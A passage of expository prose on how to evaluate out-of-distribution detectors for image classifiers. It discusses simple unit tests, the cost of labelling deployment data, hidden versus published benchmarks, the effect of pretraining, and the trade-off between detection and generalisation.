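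This limits what a benchmark result means, but a developer still learns something definite from finding that a detector accepts 84% of doughnuts. Bitterwolf and colleagues also recommend 17 simple "unit tests", such as plain black or white images, which a camera fault could produce. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of that test's images. With a ConvNeXt network, both ViM and the Mahalanobis detector accepted every black image, although they are among the stronger methods on natural photographs. A detector that fails these tests isn't ready for use with a camera that sometimes breaks, though passing them wouldn't show that it is safe.

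A developer can get closer to a representative sample by labelling inputs from deployment. The second objection is that this takes a lot of work. If one input in 1,000 is an outlier, finding 100 outliers means labelling about 100,000 inputs. Even then, a measured detection rate of 90% has a standard error of three percentage points. Labelling only the alarms is much quicker, but it doesn't find the outliers that the detector missed. In the earlier example, the detector missed ten outliers among 94,915 accepted inputs, so a random sample of 5,000 accepted inputs would contain about half an outlier on average.

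Real outliers also lose some of their value after publication, because researchers can tune their methods to them and web-scale training data may include them. Benchmark organisers can keep part of the test secret or replace it regularly. But outsiders can't check a hidden test for mistakes like the hayfields in Places. Publishing old test sets as new ones replace them would allow such checks, but would require collecting more data.

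The effect of exposure during pretraining is less clear. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet-21K gave no substantial extra benefit on the NINCO classes that also occur in that collection. Li, Lu and colleagues, by contrast, found much higher results on ImageNet-OOD after the same kind of pretraining. The two studies used different outliers and networks, so a benchmark should at least record what data each network was trained on.

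A third objection is that testers should care less about detection and more about whether a model keeps working when its inputs change. Zhang and colleagues point out that a person sorting photographs of dogs and cars wouldn't call an oddly lit dog unknown. If the system refuses to answer whenever the detector flags an input, flagging such a dog also means rejecting an image the classifier could have recognised.

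This is persuasive when the classifier can recognise the dog. But in the ImageNet-1K full-spectrum test, the classifier's accuracy on the ID data fell from 76% to 54% after the shifted images were added, so it would mislabel many of the images that a detector is supposed to accept. Better generalisation would reduce the number of mislabelled images, and so the number of shifted images that need an alarm. It can't help when a classifier of cats and dogs is shown an aeroplane, because neither label is correct.
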